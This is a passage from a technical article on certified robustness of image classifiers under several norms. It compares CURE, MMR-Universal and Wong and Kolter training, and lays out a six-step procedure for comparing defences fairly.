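Fine-tuning raises the share certified in all three norms from 3.5 to 29.3 per cent, but clean accuracy falls by more than 11 points. On MNIST, the best CURE network reaches 70.5 per cent, compared with 38.5 for l-infinity training. On TinyImageNet, the best reaches 23.5 compared with 12.9, but with only 170 test images one image is worth 0.6 points. (The abstract gives 32.0, 25.8 and 10.6 per cent as the union robustness that CURE reaches on the three datasets. These are the gains in percentage points over l-infinity training.)

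At smaller CIFAR-10 radii of 2/255, 0.25 and 0.5, CURE-Scratch has only a small advantage over training for l-infinity alone. The network trained only for l-infinity is certified in all three norms for 60.3 per cent of images, compared with 61.2 per cent for CURE-Scratch. Its l-infinity score is also 60.3 per cent, so requiring certification in the other two norms does not lower it.

Jiang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN for all three norms, but using the same software does not make the bounds equally tight. They note that l1 certification has looser bounds and less mature tools, and that their l2 training propagates a box instead of a ball. Their accuracy tables for image classifiers give no results under attack, so the l-infinity network's score of 6.0 per cent for l2 could reflect a fragile network, a loose verifier or both. CURE increases what α,β-CROWN can prove, and some of that increase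 may come from networks that are easier for it to verify under l2.

### A procedure for comparing two defences

A fair comparison needs more than one number for each defence. These steps deal with the problems described above:

1. Compare both defences within one threat model, with the same norm and the same radius. Scores at different norms or radii answer different questions. Several radii are better than one, because the order can change between them.
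2. Use a verifier suited to each norm. For l2, that means one that keeps the coupling between neurons, or a Lipschitz bound if the network was built for it. Otherwise the comparison may mostly measure the verifier's looseness.
3. Report accuracy under a strong attack next to certified accuracy. One defence is provably ahead on the test images only if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack.
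4. Run more than one verifier on each model, including one that the model was not trained for. With deterministic verifiers, an image counts as certified if any of them succeeds, so an extra verifier can only narrow the range.
5. State whether the guarantee is deterministic or probabilistic. If each non-robust image has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate, 10,000 images could yield up to ten false certificates on average. A smoothing certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many noisy samples for every prediction.
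6. For several norms, report the share of images certified under all of them. If a model certifies half of the images in each of two norms, the share certified in both could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent. An average is no substitute. The l2-trained network in the CURE table averages 44.1 per cent over the three norms and CURE-Scratch only 31.4, but the first certifies no image in all three.

### Two CIFAR-10 models compared

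The CIFAR-10 experiments by Croce and Hein include MMR-Universal and a network trained for l-infinity robustness with Wong and Kolter's relaxation. Both are evaluated against the same threat model, which combines l1 radius 2, l2 radius 0.1 and l-infinity radius 2/255, and both have deterministic guarantees. The published scores count only images certified in all three norms. The comparison therefore satisfies the first, fifth and sixth steps.

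| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified in all three norms (%) | Upper bound from attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR-Universal | 53.0 | 35.4 | 36.2 |
| Wong and Kolter's l-infinity training | 61.1 | 0 | 48.1 |

MMR-Universal's certified accuracy is 35 points higher, but the attack results don't settle which network is more robust. The other network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 48.1 per cent, and most of that range lies above or below MMR-Universal's narrow range. As the second and fourth steps explain, the range is so wide because the l1 and l2 certificates probably depend on a neuron-by-neuron relaxation, and training adapted the other network to that relaxation only for l-infinity.

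A verifier that keeps the coupling between neurons might certify many more images for Wong and Kolter's network. If it certified more than 36.2 per cent in all three norms, that network would be the more robust of the two on these images. Later l1 attacks are stronger than those available in 2019, so a better attack could instead bring the network's upper bound below 35.4 per cent and show that it is the less robust.

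In the same paper's traffic-sign experiments, MMR-Universal certifies 47.6 per cent of images in all three norms. The corresponding network trained with Wong and Kolter's method has only 12.2 per cent accuracy under attack, so no tighter verifier could reverse their order.
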